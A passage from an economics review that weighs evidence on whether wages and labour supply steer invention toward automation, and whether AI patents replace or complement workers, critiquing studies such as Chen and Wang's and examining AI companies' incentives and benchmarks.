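The response could be stronger over longer periods, because inventors learn from each other. Hémous and colleagues simulate a permanent 10 per cent fall in the skill premium, starting in 1995. Automation's average share of the sampled firms' machinery patents from 1997 to 2011 rises by 4.3 percentage points, about as much as it actually rose over the period. The wage change directly accounts for about 2 points, and most of the rest comes from firms building on other firms' automation inventions. A firm's own past automation patents slightly reduce its later ones, so the study finds no sign that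 firms get locked into automation. Hémous and colleagues warn that the simulation is not a forecast, since more automation would itself change the skill premium.

The elasticity is plausible. If patents rise in proportion to what automation saves, the elasticity would be 2 when machines cost half as much as the workers they replace, and 5 when they cost four-fifths as much.

### When more workers arrive

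If scarce labour encourages automation, an influx of workers should discourage it. About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to Germany from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union between 1990 and 2006, and most took low-skilled jobs. At first they could settle where they liked, and many chose regions with a lot of factory work. From 1996, most West German states assigned new arrivals to a region, using quotas based on measures such as population. Anyone who left within three years lost welfare benefits.

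In *Labor supply and automation innovation*, Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2024) use this policy to compare 127 regions from 1991 to 2006. They identify automation patents with a program trained on Mann and Püttmann's labels, so their definition is much broader than the keyword measure. On average, 26.9 per cent of a region's patents were for automation. A 10 per cent increase in the low-skilled workforce lowered this share by 3.3 percentage points, which means about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year in the average region. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.3 to 6.2 points. The number of other patents did not change noticeably.

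The effect was about 60 per cent smaller when Danzer and colleagues used settlement patterns from the years when immigrants could choose where to live, instead of the assignment policy. Those immigrants had gone to manufacturing regions, where firms had more to automate, and this hid part of the effect.

Wages did not measurably change in the regions that received more people. German unions and labour regulations kept pay fairly rigid, and the newcomers increased low-skilled employment and unemployment instead. The study therefore provides no wage elasticity, and Danzer and colleagues note that it does not directly test the theory that labour supply affects invention through wages. But labour supply can affect the incentive to automate even when wages are fixed, because a factory that cannot fill its vacancies gains more from a machine than one with many applicants.

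Danzer and colleagues think that firms were mainly inventing for their own factories, whereas the international study is largely about firms that sell machines to others. Most manufacturers sell well beyond their own region, so the local workforce should not matter much to their customers, which supports this explanation. The other evidence is weaker. Among manufacturing firms, large ones account for most of the decline, but they also held most of the automation patents. A 10 per cent larger workforce reduced large firms' share by 2.6 points from an average of 11.7, and small firms' share by 0.3 points from an average of 1.6. These falls are proportionally similar, and the estimate for small firms is too imprecise to rule out zero. Patents on processes, which firms often use themselves, fell only slightly more than patents on products.

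Danzer and colleagues' further conclusion that the effect occurs only in tight labour markets is doubtful. The effect does not differ statistically significantly between tight and slack regions, and the notes to the results define a tight market as one with above-average unemployment, the reverse of the usual meaning.

The effect peaked in the fourth year after the policy began and then faded. The number of arrivals was also falling, so it is hard to tell whether firms had adjusted or the shock was getting smaller. Inventors probably did invent less automation rather than just patent less of it. The remaining patents did not receive more citations, as they should have if firms had only stopped patenting their less valuable inventions.

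### When farm workers leave

The United States provides a similar case in reverse. The Bracero programme brought Mexican workers to the country for seasonal farm jobs from 1942 until Congress let it expire at the end of 1964. By then they made up about 11 per cent of seasonal farm workers, but the share varied widely by crop. Foreign workers did 55 per cent of the seasonal work on lettuce and 2 per cent on tobacco.

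*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2021) compares patents for 16 crops before and after the programme ended. The data cover 2,563 harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985, and a computer search assigns each one to the first crop its text mentions. For every extra percentage point of foreign labour a crop had used, patents rose by 3.3 per cent after the workers left. Patents for the half of the crops that had relied more on foreign labour rose by about 150 per cent relative to the other half. Patents weighted by citations rose by less, 2.3 per cent per point, so some of the extra inventions were probably minor.

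Crops that relied on Mexican workers might have been about to mechanise anyway. San addresses this mainly by predicting each crop's reliance on these workers from how close its growing counties were to Mexico and how many people of Mexican origin lived there in 1940. The estimates are then 3.0 to 4.9 per cent per point. There was also no sign that trends differed before 1965. But with only 16 crops, a few unusual ones could strongly affect the estimates.

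The study does not identify automation patents directly. San notes that a 1973 patent for a mechanical grape harvester does not contain the words "labor", "work", "job" or "replace". San instead tests whether patenting rose most for the tasks that needed the most labour, and finds that it did. Each point of foreign labour raised patents by 3.1 per cent for harvesting, which took up half of all labour, and by 0.9 per cent for cultivating, which took up about a quarter. Patents fell by 0.5 per cent for working the soil, which needed the least labour of the three. The estimates for cultivating and working the soil are statistically indistinguishable from zero. This pattern is what one would expect if inventors were trying to save labour, although a new tool for a labour-intensive task could also help workers instead of replacing them.

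The response began almost at once, which suggests that some inventions were nearly ready, and it lasted at least 15 years. The effect in Germany, by contrast, was temporary. A permanent loss of workers may have changed the direction in which farm machinery developed, whereas the German regions could go back to automating once fewer people were arriving.

As in Germany, wages do not seem to have changed much. San cites Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel, who found that ending the programme raised neither the pay nor the employment of American farm workers. San suggests that new machines may have held wages down. The two migration studies agree that the number of available workers affects which inventions appear, but neither shows that the effect works through wages. The new machines did not make up for the lost labour. In states that had used Bracero workers, farmland lost value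 in the counties that had relied on them most.

### Ageing, and evidence on innovation as a whole

In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) argue that ageing also creates a shortage of middle-aged workers for manual production jobs. Using data on exports and patents, they find more automation innovation in countries that are ageing faster. They count manual machine tools, non-automatic machines and computers among the technologies that seem more broadly labour-augmenting, and find that ageing had no effect on these.

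Hémous and colleagues combine this result with the effect of ageing on American factory workers' pay to get a wage elasticity of about 1.5. That is below their own range, though they describe the calculation as back-of-the-envelope. Other influences can also distort a comparison between countries more easily than one between firms. Germany and Japan, for example, have old populations and have led the world in automation's share of machinery patents, but they also have long traditions of making machinery.

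Studies of migration and total innovation have found mixed results. Danzer and colleagues cite work by Kirk Doran and Chungeun Yoon, who found that low-skilled immigration to the United States in the early twentieth century increased the overall rate of innovation. Hémous and colleagues cite a study of nineteenth-century Sweden, which found more innovation in places that lost more people to emigration. Both results are compatible with the evidence on automation patents. A larger workforce can discourage machines that replace workers and still encourage inventions that workers use, so total innovation could rise or fall. Migrants are also customers and sometimes inventors, which is one reason San prefers to study the Bracero programme, where the workers came only for the season.

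### What is known about augmentation

None of these studies tests the theory's prediction that a higher minimum wage reduces augmentation patents for the workers it covers. Their comparison groups contain all the inventions left after removing automation, such as machines that use less energy or break down less often. Many of these inventions neither replace workers nor augment them, so a lack of response in the whole group is little evidence about augmentation. The technologies that did not respond to ageing are somewhat closer to augmentation because they include manual machine tools, which people operate, but they also include computers, which have automated a great deal of office work.

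The best evidence on augmentation comes from Autor and colleagues, who find that demand shocks from Chinese imports and demographic change affect how quickly new job titles appear. The import effect remains when they control for exposure to augmentation patents and changes in employment, so demand seems to affect new work through some channel other than these patents.

New job titles are also a poor substitute for a count of augmentation patents. Many of the titles that followed demographic change were in low-paid personal services, which had few augmentation patents. A growing market can create a new title without any invention, by turning a sideline into a specialised job. Titles may also appear long after the inventions behind them. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, but "Airplane Designer" did not enter the Census Bureau's index until 1950.

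The shocks in that study are also changes in demand for what an occupation produces. Higher demand can raise pay and still make augmentation more profitable, whereas a minimum wage should make augmentation less profitable.

Researchers have therefore tested the response of augmentation patents to wages far less than that of automation patents. A direct test would be to find occupations whose pay rose for reasons unrelated to technology, such as a new minimum wage, and check whether their exposure to augmentation patents fell relative to that of other occupations.

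## What AI patents show about replacing and complementing workers

The best evidence on wages and automation patents comes from machinery, and the largest study ends in 2011, before AI patenting grew rapidly. Economists studying AI patents have instead looked at what happens to jobs after firms invent AI. Some use the results to classify inventions as replacing workers or complementing them, which means raising the demand for workers. These studies are relevant to the claim that AI invention leans towards replacement, but they do not test whether inventors respond to labour costs.

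### Exposure without a direction

Early patent studies of AI, such as Michael Webb's from 2019, measured only which occupations AI might affect. A high score could mean either that AI would take over an occupation's work or that it would make the people doing that work more productive.

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compares exposure measures from several studies and finds that most rank well-paid occupations as the most exposed to AI. It concludes that it is still unclear whether exposure helps or harms those workers, partly because the measures capture what AI could do but leave out the costs, laws and habits that affect whether employers adopt it.

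One way to judge whether AI patents replace or complement workers is to ask how far an invention breaks with earlier technology. *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2025) separates AI patents that improve existing tools from disruptive ones, which change how people work and can make their skills obsolete. This distinction is useful but differs from the one between augmentation and automation. A slightly better welding robot improves an existing tool and may still replace a welder, while the aeroplane was disruptive but created work for pilots and mechanics.

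### Seven kinds of AI patent

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Displacement or Augmentation?*, use employment data to determine whether AI inventions replace or complement workers. To identify the inventions, they gave the abstracts of 5.3 million US patent applications to Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5 and asked whether each invention was directly related to AI. For each AI invention, they asked seven more yes-or-no questions about whether the AI had a particular ability, such as perception or learning. They chose the seven abilities from a psychological theory of cognition and a manual of mental disorders. The resulting dataset contains more than 140,000 AI inventions by US listed companies from 2007 to 2023.

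None of the questions is about workers. To determine whom each kind of AI affects, Chen and Wang used O*NET, a US government database that rates the importance of 35 skills in each occupation. They manually linked each skill to one or more of the seven abilities. For instance, an occupation is exposed to perception AI if at least one job within it depends heavily on a skill linked to perception. They then used online career profiles to measure how employment in exposed occupations changed at the firms that owned the patents.

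The table shows the share of AI patents in each group and the estimated effect on jobs. The last column uses these estimates to calculate the change in jobs in each exposed occupation in the year after a firm with 10,000 employees goes from one patent of a given kind a year to three.

| Ability | Example of a use | Share of AI patents | Change in jobs per exposed occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Fraud detection | 60% | +0.8 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
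| Decision-making | Automated credit decisions | 52% | +1.3 |
| Learning | Recommendation engines | 34% | +2.7 |
| Perception | Medical image analysis | 29% | −1.8 |
| Engagement | Customer service software | 23% | +2.5 |
| Language | Voice translation | 9% | +2.2 |
| Creativity | Image generation | 6% | +4.2 |

The shares come from the paper's average patent counts per firm, and they add up to more than 100 per cent because the average AI patent belongs to about two groups. The paper's introduction instead describes engagement and creativity as the most common kinds, and creativity also comes first in its breakdown by industry. The column headings in that breakdown are probably in the wrong order, because a separate count by technology code matches the shares in the table.

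Based on these estimates, Chen and Wang classify perception patents as displacing and patents in five other groups as augmenting. They give inference patents neither label unless the patents also belong to another group. For engagement, learning and creativity patents, firms also hired more people with skills that the typical worker in the occupation lacked. For language and decision-making patents, firms expanded exposed occupations without this increase in new skills.

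Chen and Wang's label "augmenting" depends on whether the inventing firm goes on to employ more people, whereas in *New Frontiers* the word describes what an invention does for an occupation's output. Automated credit decisions and customer service software both belong to groups that Chen and Wang label augmenting, even though they look like automation to a loan officer or a call-centre worker.

The displacement result is one of the weakest statistically. In the example above, the 95 per cent confidence interval for perception patents runs from a loss of 0.2 jobs to a loss of 3.4 jobs. Running seven tests also gives a fair chance of finding at least one effect that is not there. After a standard correction for this, the results for language, engagement, learning and creativity would remain statistically significant, but those for perception and decision-making would not. The main estimate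 alone is weak evidence of displacement, though the result may well be real, because Chen and Wang also find that perception AI goes with lower employment in many occupations when they examine each one separately.

Skills and abilities are also only loosely linked. The occupations most strongly linked to language AI are supervisors of maintenance workers, electronic equipment mechanics and water transport workers, because their jobs require reading comprehension and monitoring. An increase in their employment is weak evidence of how AI affects translators.

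### Lucky and unlucky applicants

A growing firm may both patent more and hire more, so a simple correlation between patents and jobs would be misleading. Chen and Wang address this by using differences between patent examiners. The US patent office sends each application to a group of examiners who specialise in its technology. Applications are assigned to examiners within the group largely by chance, and some examiners approve more applications than others.

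Suppose a group of patent examiners approves 70 per cent of applications on average, but examiner A approves 80 per cent and examiner B approves 60 per cent. Two firms each file ten perception applications. If A reviews all of the first firm's applications and B reviews all of the second's, the first firm can expect eight patents and the second six. The two extra patents are due to luck, so if the firms' employment later diverges, the patents are a plausible cause. Chen and Wang add up how lenient each firm's examiners were compared with others in the same group and year, and estimate the effects on jobs using only the variation in patents that comes from this leniency.

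This is a good way to separate the effect of a patent from the firm's other circumstances. But an examiner decides only whether the firm gets the patent. The invention already exists, and a firm whose application fails can often still use it. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of winning the exclusive right to an AI invention, which may differ from the effect of the technology becoming available.

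A patent's exclusive rights keep competitors out, and a firm with less competition can grow and hire more people in all occupations. The estimates for language, engagement and creativity show some signs of this, because firms with more patents overall also added jobs in occupations that the AI in question did not affect. Some of the hiring that leads a patent to be labelled "augmenting" may therefore be ordinary growth. The perception result is harder to explain by growth, which should also have added jobs in occupations that perception AI did not affect.

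### Jobs at the inventor and jobs at the customer

A more serious limitation is that Chen and Wang count only people who work for the company that owns the patent.

For some inventions, data on the patenting company's own workers can capture the effect. One example is the insurer Allstate's patent application for a system that assesses damage to a car from photographs and can generate the payment. Allstate employs people to assess claims, so if the system replaces them, the data should show it. Other inventions may also affect workers elsewhere. IBM may use its system for answering users' support questions in its own offices, but it can also sell such a system to other companies, and the help-desk staff affected would then work for those customers.

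Suppose a software company patents a program that answers callers' questions and hires 50 people to develop and support it. The companies that buy it need 1,000 fewer call-centre workers between them. Net employment falls by 950, but Chen and Wang's method counts only the 50 new jobs and would classify the patent as augmenting.

The omission can also hide job gains. An airline that buys a good AI assistant for its mechanics might win more repair work and hire more mechanics. But replacement may be easier to miss, because a firm that sells labour-saving software gains business from the same product that eliminates jobs at its customers. By the paper's count, about 47 per cent of the AI patents belong to manufacturers, many of which make equipment for others to use.

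Another of Chen and Wang's arguments has the same problem. Firms with few employees relative to their assets file a larger share of their patents in AI than firms with many employees. Chen and Wang take this as a sign that firms do not adopt AI only to displace labour. But as the wage studies showed, a machine maker's incentive to automate depends largely on its customers' labour costs. A company with few employees may still earn most of its money from products that reduce its customers' workforces.

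Research on robots looks at the places where firms use them. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2020 that when US firms added one robot for every thousand workers, wages fell by 0.42 per cent and the share of people with a job fell by 0.2 percentage points. A study that counted only jobs at robot manufacturers would have missed those losses and might have found gains.

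Chen and Wang count language patents as augmenting, but some evidence on users of AI suggests replacement. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online freelance markets fell by 20 to 50 per cent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work rose. Both results can be true, because the company that develops translation software does not employ the freelancers who used to translate.

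Inventors' incentives also depend on what customers want. In interviews about generative AI for a Belfer Center report (2026), companies' most common aim was to reduce the amount of labour they needed. The report considers too much focus on this aim a mistake, because earlier research found higher returns when firms used such technology to innovate. If buyers focus too much on saving labour, inventors who follow the market will too. But interviews cannot show how much companies spend on each aim or what inventors patent in response.

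### Productivity, costs and market value

Chen and Wang also found that augmenting patents raised total factor productivity at the inventing firm, while displacing patents had no detectable effect on it. Displacing patents slowed the growth of operating costs, but this result appears only when the estimates rely on examiner leniency. Both kinds raised the firm's market value relative to its physical assets, so both were profitable.

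Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, found a somewhat different result for about 2,600 innovative US listed companies between 2011 and 2021. Companies that adopted AI raised their productivity and spent more on research, but their operating costs and their investment in equipment and buildings did not change significantly. This fits poorly with the idea that firms mainly use AI to cut payrolls. It is still compatible with Chen and Wang's cost result, because the study pools all kinds of AI, and most AI patents are not about perception. Costs can also stay level when a company replaces some workers and spends the savings on expansion.

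They also estimate that AI raised productivity by 8.87 per cent at companies that adopted it and lowered it by 0.7 per cent at those that did not. The gain across the whole economy was only 0.61 per cent. If adopters take business from their competitors, some of the jobs they add may be jobs that the competitors lose, so it matters to look beyond the inventing firm.

Displacing patents added to firms' market value in states with low unemployment benefits, and in states whose courts readily enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Chen and Wang reason that both conditions make layoffs cheaper. They found no clear effect in the other states. If displacing patents are worth more where layoffs are cheaper, directed technical change predicts that firms there will produce more of them. But Chen and Wang tested only the value of these patents, not their number. A significant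 effect in one group of states and an insignificant one in the other also does not prove that the effect differs between them.

### Effects across whole occupations

Researchers who follow an occupation across the whole economy can include the customers' workers. Marguerit (2025), in *Augmenting or Automating Labor?*, does this for the United States from 2015 to 2022, and measures exposure to AI that substitutes for labour separately from exposure to AI that enhances workers' output. The study's summary describes what it measures as "AI development" and does not mention patents, so the results are safer evidence about AI technology in general than about AI patents.

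Automation AI reduced employment, wages and the number of new job titles in low-skilled occupations. Augmentation AI raised wages and the number of new job titles in high-skilled ones. In *New Frontiers*, however, Autor and colleagues found no clear effect of automation on new titles. AI may differ from earlier automation in this respect, or the results may differ because the studies measure exposure differently.

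Like Mann and Püttmann, Marguerit uses an instrument that American labour-market conditions should barely influence, in this case AI development in countries with few economic ties to the United States. The method is doubtful if the same global trends drive both AI development in those countries and American jobs.

These results support the view that AI both replaces and complements workers and may increase inequality. They do not show whether automation AI or augmentation AI is more common. A small amount of automation AI could do a lot of harm to workers in low-skilled occupations even if most developers were working on augmentation.

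Two further studies cover technology in general and provide context for the AI results. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) examines nearly two centuries of invention. Because the duties of an occupation change, Liu and colleagues used a language model with web search to list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010. They then compared these tasks with the patents of the time. Over the twentieth century, technical progress consistently increased demand for occupations that required more education and paid better.

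Technology has long reduced demand for some occupations and raised it for others. Finding the same pattern in AI patents, with clerks losing and engineers gaining, would not by itself show that AI favours replacing workers over complementing them more than earlier technology did. The twentieth-century pattern might also be a poor guide to AI, since the well-paid occupations that gained from earlier technology are the most exposed to AI.

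Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, find that patents can affect the workers already in an occupation differently from the occupation as a whole. They combine measures of exposure to labour-saving and labour-augmenting patents with administrative records of American workers' earnings. Both kinds of patent predict slower earnings growth for people already in the exposed jobs. Labour-saving patents predict it for all of these workers, who are also more likely to lose their jobs. Labour-augmenting patents predict it mainly for older or highly paid workers, but Kogan and colleagues find that these patents increase employment and total pay in the occupation.

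An invented example shows how both can happen. An occupation has 100 workers, who each earn $50,000. New software makes the experience of the 20 most senior workers less valuable, and their pay falls to $45,000. The software also makes the occupation more productive, so employers hire ten newcomers at $50,000. Employment is now 10 per cent higher and total pay has risen from $5 million to $5.4 million, but a fifth of the original workers are worse off. Researchers who looked at the occupation as a whole would classify the software as augmenting, although they would find only harm if they studied those 20 workers.

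### The studies side by side

| Study | Technology and period | How it defines direction | Where it looks for effects | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Wang | US AI patents, 2007–2023 | Whether jobs grow or shrink after a patent | Exposed occupations within the inventing firm | Perception patents reduce jobs; five of the other six groups add them |
| Acharya and colleagues | AI at innovative US listed companies, 2011–2021 | No split | Firms that adopt AI and firms that do not | Higher productivity for adopters, with no significant change in operating costs |
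| Marguerit | AI development, 2015–2022 | Substitutes for labour or enhances workers' output | US occupations and industries | Losses in low-skilled work from automation AI; gains in high-skilled work from augmentation AI |
| Liu and colleagues | Patents of all kinds over nearly two centuries | Closeness to tasks, then changes in demand | US occupations | Rising demand for better-educated and better-paid occupations |
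| Kogan and colleagues | Labour-saving and labour-augmenting patents | Text of patents and job tasks | Individual US workers and occupations | Both kinds hurt some existing workers; augmenting patents raise occupational employment |

The results in the table conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Chen and Wang study staff at companies that win patents, and such companies tend to grow. Marguerit includes workers at companies that only use AI, where replacement is more likely to appear. Kogan and colleagues follow individual workers, who may lose even when their occupation gains.

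Chen and Wang's definition can also label one invention as both displacing and augmenting, and it separates the two aircraft tools no better than technology codes or text do. Both tools interpret images and recommend what to do next, so the language model would probably assign each to both perception and decision-making, and each would receive both labels.

This overlap is common among vehicle patents. Of 4,967 AI patents in that field, 2,647 involve perception and 4,274 involve decision-making, so at least 1,954 involve both, or 74 per cent of the perception patents. Many of these presumably concern self-driving vehicles. Chen and Wang would count them as displacing because they involve detecting the road, and as augmenting because they involve choosing where to go.

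### Do AI patents lean towards replacement?

None of these studies supports the claim that AI invention in general leans towards replacing workers. Taken at face value, Chen and Wang's counts suggest that more AI patents augment workers than displace them. About 63 per cent belong to at least one augmenting group, and 29 per cent count as displacing.

That majority depends heavily on decision-making patents, which make up half of the total and have a barely statistically significant effect on jobs. Without them, between 43 and 53 per cent of AI patents would still count as augmenting. Dropping perception patents as well, whose effect is about as uncertain, leaves no displacing patents. So even with these statistical doubts, the result does not lean towards replacement.

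Whether AI patents count as displacing or augmenting workers could depend on whose jobs are counted. If engagement and decision-making patents reduce employment at the companies that buy the products by more than they raise it at the companies that invent them, both groups would count as displacing. So would most AI patents, since decision-making patents alone cover 52 per cent of them. No study in the table estimates how each group affects jobs at customer companies, so this remains possible. For the same reason, Chen and Wang's figures cannot establish that AI patents lean towards augmentation either.

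A label based on average employment can also be wrong for most of the patents in a group. Perception patents cover both software that reads medical scans and software that finds buttons on a screen for an automated program to click. The button-finding software probably replaces office clerks. But the occupations most closely linked to perception in Chen and Wang's data are mechanics and their supervisors, so the job losses used to label the group may have little to do with clerks. Counting the patents in a group therefore doesn't show how many of them replace workers, because the researchers never observed that for individual patents.

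Patent trends are weak evidence of a shift towards augmenting AI. Chen and Wang report that creativity and engagement patents, which they call augmenting, grew faster than the other groups. But creativity patents started from a very low number, so even a modest increase produces a high growth rate, and they were still the smallest group over the whole period.

Most of the patents are also too old to settle an argument about present-day AI. Chen and Wang's sample ends in 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, and applications often spend years at the patent office. The claim that AI has taken the wrong direction was first made about the systems of 2019, and these patents are reasonable evidence about those systems, but the 2026 version of the claim is about later ones.

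Finally, counting patents gives each one the same weight, while the claim is about effort and money. If a company spends $10 million on each of two augmenting inventions and $1 billion on a displacing one, it has twice as many augmenting patents as displacing ones, even though it spent fifty times as much on displacement. Estimating which way investment leans would require research budgets for each project, which companies rarely publish.

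## Whether the theory's conditions hold for AI research

Even complete research budgets would not explain why AI companies spend as they do. Directed technical change offers an explanation, but economists have tested it mainly on machines for factories and farms. Five conditions matter if the theory is to carry over to AI:

- Inventors earn more when their inventions save customers more labour.
- Automation and augmentation are separate projects, so a dollar for one is a dollar less for the other.
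- Expected profit decides which project gets the money.
- Researchers can tell whose wage matters.
- Research costs about the same in both directions.

Some of these conditions matter more than others. If companies fund research regardless of what it might earn, or if most research serves both automation and augmentation, the theory cannot explain the mix of inventions. But if AI companies respond to lawyers' pay instead of welders' pay, or to the number of app users instead of wages, the theory still works, and economists would only have to measure a different price or market.

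### Who pays for AI, and for what

AI companies that sell to businesses describe their market much as a robot maker would. The Wall Street Journal reported that in August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’ is worth*). A company's total addressable market is the annual revenue it would earn if it captured its entire market. Anthropic reportedly based its figure on all the work that AI models could do, rather than on what businesses spend on software. Alex Brunicki, a venture capital investor, told Nolan that if AI does a job from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

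The figure is close to worthless as a forecast. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year at the end of July, or 0.2 per cent of $30 trillion, and the estimate appears to count the whole value of the work rather than what customers would save. But the figure suggests that the company expects, or wants investors to expect, that customers will pay for AI out of their wage bills.

How much of the saving an AI company can keep depends on competition. Suppose a business pays a worker $40 to review a contract, and a model can do it with $1 of computing. A sole supplier could charge almost $40, or almost $44 after a 10 per cent pay rise. If a rival offers an equally good model for $3 a contract, the supplier can charge only about $3, both before and after the pay rise. Higher wages then increase its revenue only if customers use the model to review more contracts. Brunicki thinks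 cheaper, specialised models built on open-source systems could limit Anthropic's prices in this way. A rise in wages may therefore increase AI companies' revenue less than it increases the revenue of a robot maker with a strong patent.

Competition can also affect the direction of research. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites Acemoglu's finding that differences in mark-ups can steer innovation away from what is best for society. If many companies sell general models that can review contracts, but only one sells a good assistant for aircraft mechanics, the higher mark-up on the assistant would favour augmentation.

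Consumer products have a weaker link to wages. A free chatbot with advertising earns more when it has more users or when advertisers pay more, and a rise in accountants' pay has little effect on either. The price of a consumer subscription doesn't follow accountants' pay either. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* describes Anthropic's growth as mostly corporate. It also reports a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4 per cent of US internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 per cent for ChatGPT and 27.4 per cent for Gemini. OpenAI and Google therefore have more reason than Anthropic to design for consumers.

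Consumer and business use are hard to separate, since more than 60 per cent of American AI users say they use these tools for work. Employees who pay for their own subscriptions presumably don't want to be replaced, though they may be glad to hand over the dull parts of their jobs.

Acemoglu and colleagues name both automation and digital advertising as sources of profit that discourage dominant firms from building pro-worker tools. But advertising does not reward a company for replacing workers, and it weakens the link between research and labour costs in both directions. The condition holds reasonably well for sales to businesses and poorly for consumer products, where the number of users matters more than wages.

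### One model for both directions

In Acemoglu's 2002 model, each machine works with one kind of labour, so an inventor has to choose which kind to invent for. The developer of a general-purpose AI model doesn't have to make that choice, because the same model could run both the Aviation Maintenance Automator and the AMT Assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this, writing that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision of how to use the technology.

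People already use the same models both to automate work and to augment it. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of conversations with an AI system, separates the work activities that the AI assists with from those it performs itself. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Anthropic's index of how people use Claude, which classifies 52 per cent of tasks as augmenting, up from 47 per cent in 2025. That label describes how the person and the AI worked together and doesn't measure whether the employer will still need the person next year.

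Shared research makes the overall budget less sensitive to wages. Suppose a company expects a better model to earn $600 million from uses that replace workers and $600 million from uses that create new tasks. In the earlier example with a $28,000 machine, a 10 per cent pay rise made automation a third more valuable and the new task 40 per cent less valuable. With the same changes here, the model would earn $800 million from automation and $360 million from new tasks. The total would fall only from $1,200 million to $1,160 million, so the company would have little reason to change its spending on the model, even though the incentive to automate would be much stronger and the incentive to create new tasks much weaker.

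The company still has to decide which products to build on the model. If it spends $1 billion on the model and $50 million each on an automation product and an augmentation product, moving all the product money to automation would redirect less than 5 per cent of the total budget, although a study of the products alone would show a complete shift to automation.

Training is not entirely neutral either, because a developer can train a model to work alone for hours or to ask good questions and admit when it is unsure. Kulveit et al. argue that most tests reward confident answers, so developers have little reason to work on the skills a model needs to be a good colleague.

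This condition fails the most clearly of the five, so the theory doesn't apply to research that improves a model in general. It can still apply to products and to the parts of training that favour one use over another.

### Profit, ambition and benchmarks

Many AI researchers want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a pursuit that Acemoglu and colleagues call an ideology. They argue that it has shaped the field from the start and makes companies less likely to build pro-worker tools. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Acemoglu said at the launch of their essay that government alone could not redirect AI and that industry researchers would have to change their priorities.

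If researchers want AGI for its own sake, wages won't change what they work on, and the theory fails. However, a company that cares only about profit would also pursue AGI if it expected to earn even a small part of the world's wage bill. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic published before its planned share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI. By this account, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. That is a commercial reason to automate research, although the reward is speed rather than savings on researchers' salaries.

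We therefore can't tell from AI companies' spending on AGI whether ambition or profit mainly drives their research. It would be more informative to know how often they turn down profitable work on assistants because it doesn't bring them closer to AGI.

Expecting AGI can also make augmentation look unprofitable. Suppose an assistant costs $100 million to develop and would earn $30 million a year for ten years. A company that expects AGI to make the assistant obsolete after three years expects to earn only $90 million, so it won't develop the assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues mention this possibility, though they doubt that AGI is near. The company may be wrong about AGI, but it is still following expected profit.

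#### Tests that compare AI with people

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, may also steer research. Kulveit and colleagues point out that researchers usually consider a problem solved when an AI working alone beats a human. They argue that this encourages developers to build substitutes for people.

Kulveit and colleagues cite research showing that a team can do worse with a more accurate AI model, because people find its mistakes harder to predict. Suppose one diagnostic tool is right in 90 of 100 repairs and consistently does poorly on rusted parts. Mechanics learn to double-check those parts and catch nine of the ten mistakes, so the team gets 99 repairs right. Another tool is right in 93 repairs, but its mistakes follow no pattern and mechanics catch only one of the seven. The team then gets 94 right, even though the second tool would score higher on a benchmark that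 tested the tools alone.

Newer benchmarks use more realistic work. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. *JobBench* (2026) criticises workplace benchmarks that choose tasks for their economic value, because this tells "a replacement story". Its own 130 tasks, drawn from 35 occupations, are those that experts most want to hand over. This is a better way to find out what workers want, but an agent that does these tasks still does work that people did before, which is automation by the definition used for patents, even if it is welcome.

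Benchmarks as a whole don't follow the wage bill very closely. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matched 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with 1,016 US occupations. The tasks were concentrated in programming, while most employment and economic value are in other kinds of work. This finding and the complaint in *JobBench* can both be right, though they seem to conflict, if a few newer benchmarks use valuable tasks and the rest mostly test programming.

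The focus on programming is only weak evidence that developers ignore profit. Programmers are well paid, a computer can check much of their work, and better coding tools speed up an AI company's own research. Benchmarks also show what developers test, which may differ from what they spend money on.

#### The pull of past investment

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that leading AI companies have built their skills and sales around automation software, and may see pro-worker tools as a threat to it. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from the Automator. The Assistant would bring in $120 million a year, but $80 million of that would replace earnings from the Automator as customers switched. The company would gain only $40 million, while a start-up would gain the full $120 million.

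Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that start-ups will fill the gap, because many of them build on the large companies' platforms and hope to sell their technology, or themselves, to those companies. This is plausible, but Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how strong the effect is, and in machinery Hémous and colleagues found no sign that firms get locked into automation.

Path dependence of this kind is consistent with the theory. A company that stays with automation because its staff already know how to build it is still maximising profit, and Acemoglu's model includes a parameter for path dependence. Past investment makes a small change in wages less likely to redirect research, but if research does shift, the same effect reinforces the new direction.

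### Whose wage matters?

In machinery, higher wages for low-skilled workers encourage automation patents and higher wages for high-skilled workers discourage them, probably because automated equipment needs skilled staff. For example, a machine that replaces a clerk earning $40,000 a year, but costs $20,000 in engineers' time and $8,000 in other expenses, would save $12,000 a year. A 1 per cent rise in clerks' pay would increase that saving by $400, or 3.3 per cent, while a 1 per cent rise in engineers' pay would reduce it by $200, or 1.7 per cent.

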